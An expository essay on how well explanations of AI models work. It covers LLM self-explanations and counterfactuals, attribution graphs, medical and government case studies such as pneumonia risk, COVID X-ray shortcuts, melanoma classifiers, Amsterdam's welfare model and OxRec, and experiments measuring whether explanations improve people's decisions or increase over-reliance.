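An explanation that leaves things out may still teach people something about the model. To measure this, Mayne and colleagues showed a second model how the first had answered one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The second model then had to predict the first one's answer for another real patient whose record differed in one or two entries. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

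gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is one third, because a third of the errors have been removed. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. By subject, it was highest for a set of diabetes cases (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%). *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations also helped human participants, although the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the cases.

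Most of this gain doesn't require self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 30–36% to 28–33%. Most of the help apparently comes from a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer. The remaining advantage was small but appeared in all five model families, so the explanations seem to carry some information that an unrelated model lacks.

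Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For the leading models, the figure was about 7%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers are equal. With the genders reversed, it swerved. A hospital could reasonably use explanations to give staff a general sense of how a model behaves on similar patients, but a 7% error rate is too high to base a treatment on a single explanation.

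### Asking for the smallest change

A user can also ask the model what would have changed its answer. The reply is a counterfactual explanation, which anyone can check by submitting the altered case. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) made early checks of this kind in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They found that results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, and advised against trusting self-explanations in general.

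Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also tested whether the proposed change was the smallest one that works. This is normally impossible to establish for free text, so they built tasks with only two to four features, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns over $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, and the researchers collected the model's answer to every one to find exactly where its decisions flipped. They then asked seven models for changes and tried each change in a fresh conversation, so the earlier answer couldn't influence the new one.

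When the researchers asked for a change that would flip the answer, the models nearly always found one, but it was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time but overshot by 16% to 50% of the whole range of cases, depending on the task. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest available house 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models made small edits that usually failed to flip the answer. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest change 15% of the time.

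For the refused applicant in the running example, the two failures would be "earn 500 and save 500", which is true but useless, and "save 3", which leads to another refusal. Difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain these failures, because o3 could always pick the nearest of four cases. The researchers read 30 reasoning texts from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found no attempt by the model to predict its own answers. Instructing the model to make such predictions raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

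Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models for the smallest realistic change to a medical question that would make a particular other option correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In one success, raising a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg doubled the correct dose of a blood thinner. In one failure, the model changed a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman, and the answer stayed the same. The target was simply the first other option on the list, which made the task harder because some targets may need an entirely different disease. Language models did all the judging, with no clinicians involved.

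*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also compares the model's edits with the words that human readers marked as evidence. Those words show what should matter, which may differ from what the model used.

Since the models can't be relied on to know which change will work, a program can test their suggestions and ask again. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes a method called iFlip, in which a language model edits a text and the program runs the result through the classifier being explained. If the decision doesn't flip, the language model gets feedback and tries again, stopping at the first success. On news articles, one language model flipped the classifier's choice of topic 42% of the time with a single attempt. A rival method, which revises edits without feedback from the classifier, reached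 64%, and iFlip reached 90%. However, the edits had to be larger, and iFlip often still failed on pairs of sentences where one may contradict the other.

Wang and colleagues tried feedback that named the words with the highest SHAP values. In one set of tests, this worked slightly better on the news articles than naming random words, but worse on some of the sentence pairs. Trying again and knowing when to stop seem to matter more than choosing the words by SHAP value.

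The classifiers in these experiments were small, older language models that sorted film reviews, news and sentence pairs, so the success rates may not carry over to a large model reading loan applications. The procedure is sound for a bank to copy, because it reports only changes that it has tested on the model, but the bank would have to restrict which edits are allowed. If formal writing raises the chance of approval, as it did in the Gemma models, the smallest edit that works could be a more formal covering letter, and an applicant who wants recourse would learn nothing about their finances.

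### Following the steps inside the model

All these tests compare a model's input text with its output text. Researchers who have the model's weights can also look for the steps in between. In the case of the newborn with the cleft palate and the malformed vessel, a model that answers "low parathyroid hormone" may have first inferred DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes all three problems. Or it may have learned to associate the words directly, without an intermediate step that corresponds to the disorder.

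An attribution graph is a diagram that helps tell these apart. Researchers train a more readable stand-in network that re-expresses the numbers computed by a language model's layers as a limited set of active concepts. They name each concept by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given question, they calculate how much each concept contributes to later concepts and to the answer, and draw the largest contributions as arrows. In this case, arrows might run from the cleft palate and the heart defect to "DiGeorge syndrome", and from there to the hormone.

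The graph is a hypothesis that must be tested on the original model. The researchers suppress the numbers that represent DiGeorge syndrome while the model answers. If the answer changes, the model probably used that concept to reach it. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a medical example in which suppressing an internal concept changed the answer. This is stronger evidence than a written explanation because it comes from intervening in the calculation. But the stand-in never matches the model perfectly, so the graph omits some of the calculation. Each graph also covers only one question, which falls far short of the whole-model scan that Amodei hopes for.

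Medical researchers have hardly begun to use such evidence. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, a review from October 2026, found no clinical study that intervened on a model's internal concepts or compared its internal reasoning with its written reasoning. Work of this kind exists only for general-purpose models. In hiring, for instance, Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier experiments showing that internal representations of demographic groups drive biases like those in their own results.

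A hospital that buys access to a commercial model can't run these experiments, because it doesn't have the weights. It could run them on an open-weight medical model such as Google's MedGemma, but its staff would be doing new research instead of applying an established test.

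## Case reports of faults found by asking why a model decided

In real use, no one plants faults in a model or has a list of its faults to check an explanation against. People have still found serious faults in medical and government models by asking what the outputs were based on. In some cases they found the fault through the explanation. In others, a test on new data had already exposed a failure, and the explanation only helped them understand why it happened.

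### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records, they assigned a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features.

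The project also tried a program that expressed its model as readable rules, one of which gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

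The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care. The project used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find and change its asthma weight.

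Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up one curve per feature and ten terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can see from each curve where the risk rises or falls. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 86% of the time, against 84% for logistic regression on the same records. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. It is hard to tell from the records how far to raise it, because they contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

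Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed this fault, because the asthmatic patients among them had received the same care. Correcting the asthma term would probably even lower the model's test score. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model good for health insurers but not for decisions about treatment. This is the best case for explanation, because a readable model revealed something that ordinary testing could not. Recognizing the fault also took someone who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Nobody looked inside the neural networks to confirm that they had the same fault.

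### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

In 2020, many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what the networks relied on. The usual training data combined COVID films copied from journal articles and websites (408 in their version) with films of other patients from a single US hospital (112,120). Any difference between the two sources, even in the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

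DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on a second collection, in which both the COVID and non-COVID films came from the Valencia region of Spain. On unseen films from the collection they were trained on, both sets of networks ranked a COVID film above a non-COVID film more than 99% of the time. When the researchers tested each set on the other collection, the figure fell to 76% in one direction and 70% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. The test at new hospitals had therefore revealed a serious problem before anyone looked at a heat map.

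The researchers tested two explanations other than shortcuts, and neither explained the loss of accuracy. The networks might have been too complex, but simpler models lost just as much accuracy. Differences in labelling might also have caused the drop. Films in journal articles probably show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the Spanish COVID films might show nothing. The researchers relabelled those films, counting as positive only the ones in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap in accuracy remained.

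They then made heat maps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, or the edges of the film. The tests with planted watermarks had shown that a highlighted letter is, by itself, weak evidence that the network relies on it. So the researchers swapped the letters between a COVID film and a film without COVID. The network's estimated probability that the second patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Out of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised it more. The COVID film's score fell, but the network still rated it about 99% likely to be positive, so it did not rely on the letters alone.

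The networks' failure could therefore be discovered without heat maps, but the maps suggested what to test next. They also helped identify a problem that testing at a new hospital can miss. The networks used the patient's position, which differed between COVID and other films in the same way in both collections. A network can do fairly well at a new hospital by recognising how staff positioned the sicker patients.

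DeGrave and Janizek proposed changing the data rather than the networks. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they recommend that every hospital in a study contribute X-rays of patients both with and without COVID-19, and that doctors help look for misleading clues beforehand.

Heat maps from another COVID-19 project could easily have given people false reassurance. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found that their network relied on areas of the lung that radiologists also considered important, but their experiments showed that the dataset had introduced a bias.

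### Making and reading a counterfactual image

A heat map can mark a letter in a corner, but it is poorly suited to showing that a model responds to a pinker tint across the whole photograph. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used generated counterfactual images to look for such influences. They examined five classifiers that try to tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Two of the five were smartphone apps. The procedure, later published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, runs as follows:

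1. The researchers train a second network, the generator, to redraw photographs of skin. During training, the generator scores well if its picture looks real, stays close to the original, and moves the classifier's output to a chosen value. It loses marks for changes that don't affect the output.
2. For each photograph, the generator draws two versions, one that the classifier should call benign and one that it should call malignant. Comparing these two with each other guards against mistaking a change that the generator makes to every picture for one that matters.
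3. The researchers run both versions through the classifier and discard the pair if either falls on the wrong side of the threshold. They also discard pairs with visible flaws, such as marks like water droplets.
4. Two dermatologists look at the remaining pairs separately, in random order, without knowing which version the classifier called malignant. They choose the one that looks more like melanoma, then describe the differences in their own words.
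5. The researchers count how often each difference appears, and whether it belongs mostly to the malignant or the benign versions.

In one pair of images made for the Scanoma app, the malignant version had a darker mole and more brown spots on the surrounding skin. The generator had learned to change only what affected the app's output, so both differences probably pushed the app towards "malignant". Because a single pair could be misleading, the dermatologists examined thousands of pairs.

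All five classifiers responded to how dark the mole was, usually in the direction a dermatologist would expect. But they also used the skin around it. Hair, skin grooves and a pink tint affected some outputs, and the same tint moved one classifier's output towards "malignant" and another's away from it. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was consistently associated with "malignant" outputs.

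DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about pink tint without the generator by shifting the colour of all 20,260 photographs in one collection. The classifier DeepDerm gave more benign outputs for pinker photographs and Scanoma gave more malignant ones, as the counterfactual images had suggested. The researchers could not check most of the other findings this way because no reliable tool can add a feature such as an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else. The counts also don't measure the size of an effect, since a dermatologist may overlook a faint change that greatly alters the output.

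Here too, testing had already revealed a problem. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on photographs from Stanford clinics that were not in their training data, and earlier research had found that such classifiers do worse on dark skin. The audit suggested that this may be because darker skin itself pushes the output towards cancer, but that remains a hypothesis because the generator can't separate skin tone from dim lighting. The researchers could not repair other people's products, but they advised regulators to check that test photographs match the lighting, cameras and skin tones of real use.

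Image generators have improved since then. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones. Realistic images are easier to read, but they can still give a false impression of the classifier, so checks like the colour shift remain necessary.

### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam tried to prevent faults by choosing a readable model from the start for Smart Check, which scored welfare applications to decide which ones to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project. The city used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that Caruana has also used on the pneumonia data. Its 15 features included the applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, age and nationality, and tried to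 avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

Despite this, the first version was biased. In a trial on past applications, it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city then changed how much each past case counted in training, and the gap nearly disappeared. In the government's algorithm register on Overheid.nl, the city listed the bias analysis as an advantage of the coming pilot.

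In the summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others. The model sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, but was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigating. The city stopped the pilot that November and went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had also found to be biased.

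Both times, the city found the bias by counting wrongly flagged people in each group. Reading the model could not have replaced this count, because a curve shows how the number of addresses changes the score, but not which groups move house often or how many flagged people have done nothing wrong. The curve also doesn't show that more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suspects that this mismatch made the threshold too low. The readable model was one of several things that gave officials confidence, and the bias test on past applications probably reassured them more.

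### A public formula with the wrong numbers

A simple, published formula can also give wrong results for years without anyone noticing. Since 2018, the Dutch probation service has used OxRec, a tool that uses 13 facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to reoffend within two years. Probation officers weigh the result in their advice to prosecutors and courts. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026) found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms") that the software had never calculated the risk correctly. It swapped the formulas for prisoners and people not in prison, used a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 for drug problems, and treated everyone as free of severe mental illness.

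The inspectors found the swapped formulas and the wrong weight by comparing the program code with the published tool. They then simulated every combination of inputs and estimated that these and other flaws put about 21% of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, usually one that was too low. The figure could differ for the people the service actually assessed, because some combinations are much more common than others. The inspectors did not examine how the errors affected advice or sentences.

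OxRec adds up weighted features, so officers could have had an exact explanation of every result, but their screens didn't show the weights. Showing them might not have helped much, because an officer who saw a weight of 0.512 for drug problems would have had no reason to doubt it. The explanation would have been faithful to the faulty software. A counterfactual had a better chance of exposing the swap. In the faulty software, changing an entry from "prisoner" to "not a prisoner" would normally have raised the predicted risk, whereas the published formulas lower it. Officers had little encouragement to test such changes, and an internal podcast compared their judgement without OxRec to tossing a coin.

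After the inspectors warned the service in July 2025, it began correcting the software. The Inspectorate recommended suspending OxRec if the service could not do this quickly.

### The searches that found nothing

These cases show that people can find real faults by examining what a model's outputs depend on, but not how many faults they miss. Teams that find nothing seldom publish the result, and if they did, readers couldn't tell whether the model was sound or the search had failed. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, asked which other bad patterns the pneumonia networks had learned that the readable rules missed, and nobody knows the answer. The dermatologists, likewise, could report only differences they noticed and could describe. Researchers have to plant faults themselves to estimate how often a search fails.

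## Controlled experiments with people who receive explanations

Researchers can also mix wrong outputs in with right ones and count how many of the wrong ones people catch. If explanations do what DARPA hoped, people who see them should accept more of a model's right outputs and fewer of its wrong ones.

### Scoring right and wrong outputs separately

A good experiment compares three groups: people who decide alone, people who see the model's output, and people who see the output with an explanation. The explanation's effect is the difference between the second and third groups. Comparing only the first and third mostly measures the effect of the output, because any decent model improves the answers of people who are less accurate than it is.

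Researchers also have to score the cases the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong. Suppose radiologists decide whether each of 100 X-rays shows a collapsed lung, with help from a model that classifies 80 of them correctly.

| | Output only | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| **Correct diagnoses (of 100)** | **80** | **80** |
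| Outputs accepted (of 100) | 76 | 92 |

The explanation makes the radiologists accept 92 of the model's outputs instead of 76, and they would probably report more trust in a questionnaire. But they still make 80 correct diagnoses, because they get eight more cases right when the model is correct and eight fewer when it is wrong. Over-reliance doubles, because they accept 16 wrong outputs instead of 8.

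The two averages match only because of how many wrong outputs the researchers included. Suppose the radiologists accept right outputs and reject wrong ones at the same rates as before. The explanation then raises their correct diagnoses from about 84 to 91 per 100 if the model is right 95% of the time, but lowers them from 75 to 65 if it is right 60% of the time. An experiment's average is a poor guide to practice unless the model errs about as often as in real use.

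Measuring over-reliance also requires people who decide alone, since a doctor can reach the same wrong diagnosis as the model without following it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors who could see an AI's wrong suggestion gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran in the background and doctors couldn't see its suggestion, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance.

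### Heat maps and dermatologists' signs

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. The 457 clinicians, from 13 US states, reviewed written cases with chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw some cases without a model, some with a standard model's predictions and some with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

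Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost, though their true effect could plausibly be anything from almost three points worse to seven points better. Even a seven-point improvement would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without the biased model.

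*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that names recognised signs of melanoma in dermatologists' own terms and marks where it detected them. Dermatologists trusted this system more than one without explanations and were more confident in their diagnoses, but they were not significantly more accurate.

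A follow-up did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images with only the AI's output and then again with explanations. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because the explanations always came second, on images the dermatologists had already seen, some of the gain may come from a second look. The researchers also tracked eye movements and found that dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the system, which suggests that disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing.

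### The same explanation for lay people and doctors

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with and without help from a model that was right about ten of them. One group saw the model's output and its confidence. The others saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar photographs with the same label as the output, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. Xu, Hu and colleagues measured people's accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the model's help.

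| Help | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The kinds of help that improved accuracy most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations mainly make people agree with the model. Written reasons still gave the largest overall gain (7.7 points, against 4.8 for the bare output) because the model was usually right, but the overall differences between the four groups could be due to chance. By these figures, written reasons would do worse than the bare output only if the model's accuracy fell below about 58%. But that calculation counts all mistakes equally, and mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole is much worse than sending someone to a doctor unnecessarily.

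People were also poor at judging the reasons. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the model was right, low-quality written reasons improved people's answers more than low-quality heat maps or similar photographs did. In one case where the model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, one of the written reasons was that the mole's two halves didn't match. A lay person can see that a mole is lopsided but probably doesn't know that harmless moles can be lopsided too.

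Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong outputs hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them, and the researchers concluded that expertise protects doctors from being misled. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the model, so wrong outputs could not lower their accuracy much. The conclusion has some support from 320 medical students who did the same task and deferred to the model more than the doctors did.

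Written reasons raised the doctors' accuracy the least, by 17.7 points compared with about 26 for the model's output alone, though this difference could be due to chance. But they made the doctors' confidence a better indicator of whether they were right, which could help a doctor decide when to refer a patient to a specialist.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

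### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The most favourable recent result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis. Radiologists with the step-by-step version were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those with the short answer.

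Some of this gain probably came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to explain its steps also made it more accurate. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the short answer and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. The radiologists with step-by-step explanations still did best after the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy. But their advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. That restriction also removed the cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

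Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that seeing the steps helps doctors recognise and override wrong advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the short answer 30.6% of the time. When the diagnosis was right, they followed the step-by-step version slightly more often if its explanation contained errors (94.0%) than if it didn't (90.8%). These comparisons are rough because the two formats had errors in different cases, but they don't suggest that radiologists were checking the steps closely.

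The list of five diagnoses was clearly worse. When its first diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed that diagnosis 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

The paper calls the step-by-step format a chain of thought, but its sample answer states the diagnosis first and then supports it, so the answer is closer to a self-explanation than to a true chain of thought.

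### Averages over many experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that pools 33 experiments to estimate average effects. People who had a model with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had a model without explanations. A standard deviation measures how much participants' scores vary. If it were ten points on a 100-question test, adding explanations to the model would lead to about one more right answer.

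Even this may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.05 in the experiments with a low risk of bias, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance.

An average close to zero could mean that explanations have almost no effect, or that they help when the model is right and harm when it is wrong. Haag could not examine how the model's accuracy changed the effect, because most of the experiments either didn't report accuracy or used models of similar accuracy. The trial by Xu and colleagues suggests that the average is small partly because gains and losses cancel out.

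Haag's result agrees with a broader 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 74 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference to this. In the newer medical trials, people working with AI also did worse than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues' lay participants reached 75.8% accuracy with a model that was right 83.3% of the time, and GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues.

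Some medical reviews report more favorable results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies, and more trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. But many of these studies compared doctors' performance before and after they received help, so gains that come from the model can be mistaken for gains from the explanations. For example, one improvement the review counts is a rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, where doctors received a model's help and heat maps together. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports more mixed results, with explanations improving performance in five of 13 studies, making no difference in six and making it worse in two.

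Explanations probably help in some settings, but a hospital can't assume that adding them to a model will make its doctors more accurate. Results like these are one reason some researchers would rather rely on clinical validation of the model.

### Small groups and artificial tasks

Many medical experiments are too small to detect a modest effect. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) found that studies with clinicians typically had fewer than 25 participants. Some research never tests explanations on people. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for bedside imaging, and none tested whether clinicians understood an explanation or changed a decision because of it.

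Students and online volunteers are easier to recruit than doctors, but they are doubtful substitutes. In Xu and colleagues' study, medical students deferred to the model more than doctors did, so an experiment with students alone would probably have overstated how easily the model misleads practising doctors. Lay participants are the right people to test when the product is an app for the public.

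The tasks also leave out much of ordinary practice. The doctors in Xu and colleagues' study had to diagnose from a photograph, without examining the patient or knowing the medical history. Having that information might help doctors catch more of the model's mistakes, though they might catch fewer when they are tired and have a full waiting room. Most of these experiments test people only once, so they can't show whether doctors learn over several months which outputs to distrust, or stop checking a model that is nearly always right.

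### Ranges instead of single points

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested an idea similar to explanation cards with 236 people who estimated house prices with help from a model. Some participants saw a single-point counterfactual, for example that the model would have predicted a price above some level if the house had 130 square metres. Others saw a range, for example that this holds for any size between 125 and 150 square metres. The rest saw a score for each feature's importance or no explanation.

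In the first part, participants saw the facts about a house, the model's prediction and their assigned explanation, if any, then estimated the true price. Those who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than those without an explanation. The estimated benefit of single points was three quarters as large, but it was not significant. No explanation type differed significantly from another, so the experiment doesn't establish that ranges are better than single points.

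Röber and colleagues treat the smaller errors as a sign of better understanding, but participants could also have reduced their errors by staying closer to the model's prediction, which was generally better than their own judgement. The second part tested understanding more directly by asking participants to predict the model's output for new houses without seeing it. None of the explanations significantly improved these predictions.

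The evidence that ranges increased trust is stronger. In the last part, participants chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the model do it. Those who had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than the control group, while those who had seen single points or importance scores did not. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. Choosing the model was usually sensible here, so the result doesn't show whether ranges would also make people trust a bad model.

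Developers usually judge counterfactuals by technical measures instead of asking people. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven such measures with ratings from 167 people. The measures included how many features change, how far the altered case is from the original, and how closely it resembles the training data. Participants rated 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as how plausible, understandable and satisfying they were.

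The measures were generally only weakly related to the ratings, and the relationship varied between the three subjects. Combining several measures didn't reliably improve the predictions. With at most 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could detect only strong relationships, and the average ratings were so similar that there was little variation to predict. Still, a developer can't assume that people will prefer a counterfactual because it changes fewer features.

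The technical measures can still be useful despite poor ratings. An applicant may dislike being told to save another £3,000 but still qualify for the loan by doing so.

### Explaining a lost case

Explanations can also affect whether people challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that an AI-assisted court had ruled against them. Some read about how the AI worked, others read about how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales.

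Participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they read how it reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the rise in trust to participants feeling that the court respected them.

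Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, and that hearings and more interpretable decisions narrow the gap. Someone who understands a correct ruling can avoid the cost of a hopeless appeal and may feel better about how the court treated them.

Explanations may also lead people to accept wrong rulings. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* gives two reasons for letting people contest a ruling: it corrects errors, and it respects their dignity. An explanation that makes people feel respected but discourages justified appeals serves their dignity but leaves more errors uncorrected. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and explanations reduce the share who appeal from 60% to 45%, whether or not the ruling was wrong. The court hears 12 fewer unjustified appeals, but even if every justified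 appeal succeeds, three more people are left with a wrong ruling.

A good explanation would discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against wrong ones. The published scores don't separate the two, but one detail is worrying. Reading how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as reading how it had reached its recommendation, although a general description gives people little basis for judging their own case. A court that wanted fewer appeals could therefore publish a reassuring description of its software and tell people nothing about the evidence against them. The experiment also measured intentions after an imagined loss, and people who have lost a home or custody of a child may react differently. (What consumers actually complain about after receiving a score is a separate matter.)

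### Reasons and ways to check the answer

A quick way to check an output may be more useful than the model's reasons to someone deciding whether to accept it. A loan applicant, for example, can check the date of a missed payment more easily than the number of points it took off their score.

The same explanation can sometimes both show how a model reached its output and help a person check that output. When the system built by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues marks a sign of melanoma, a dermatologist can look at that spot and see whether the sign is there. This can help the dermatologist check the diagnosis even if the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that the model reached its output in some other way. A perfectly faithful heat map may not help if it only shows that the model used the middle of the mole.

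But checking takes knowledge, which may be why written reasons did the most harm to Xu and colleagues' lay participants when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest showing the public similar photographs instead, because these encourage people to compare cases for themselves, but their results don't really support this. Similar photographs did less harm than written reasons in those cases, but more than heat maps or the bare output. All the photographs had the same label as the model's output, so people saw only examples that seemed to confirm it. Showing the most similar melanomas next to the most similar harmless moles might be a fairer test.

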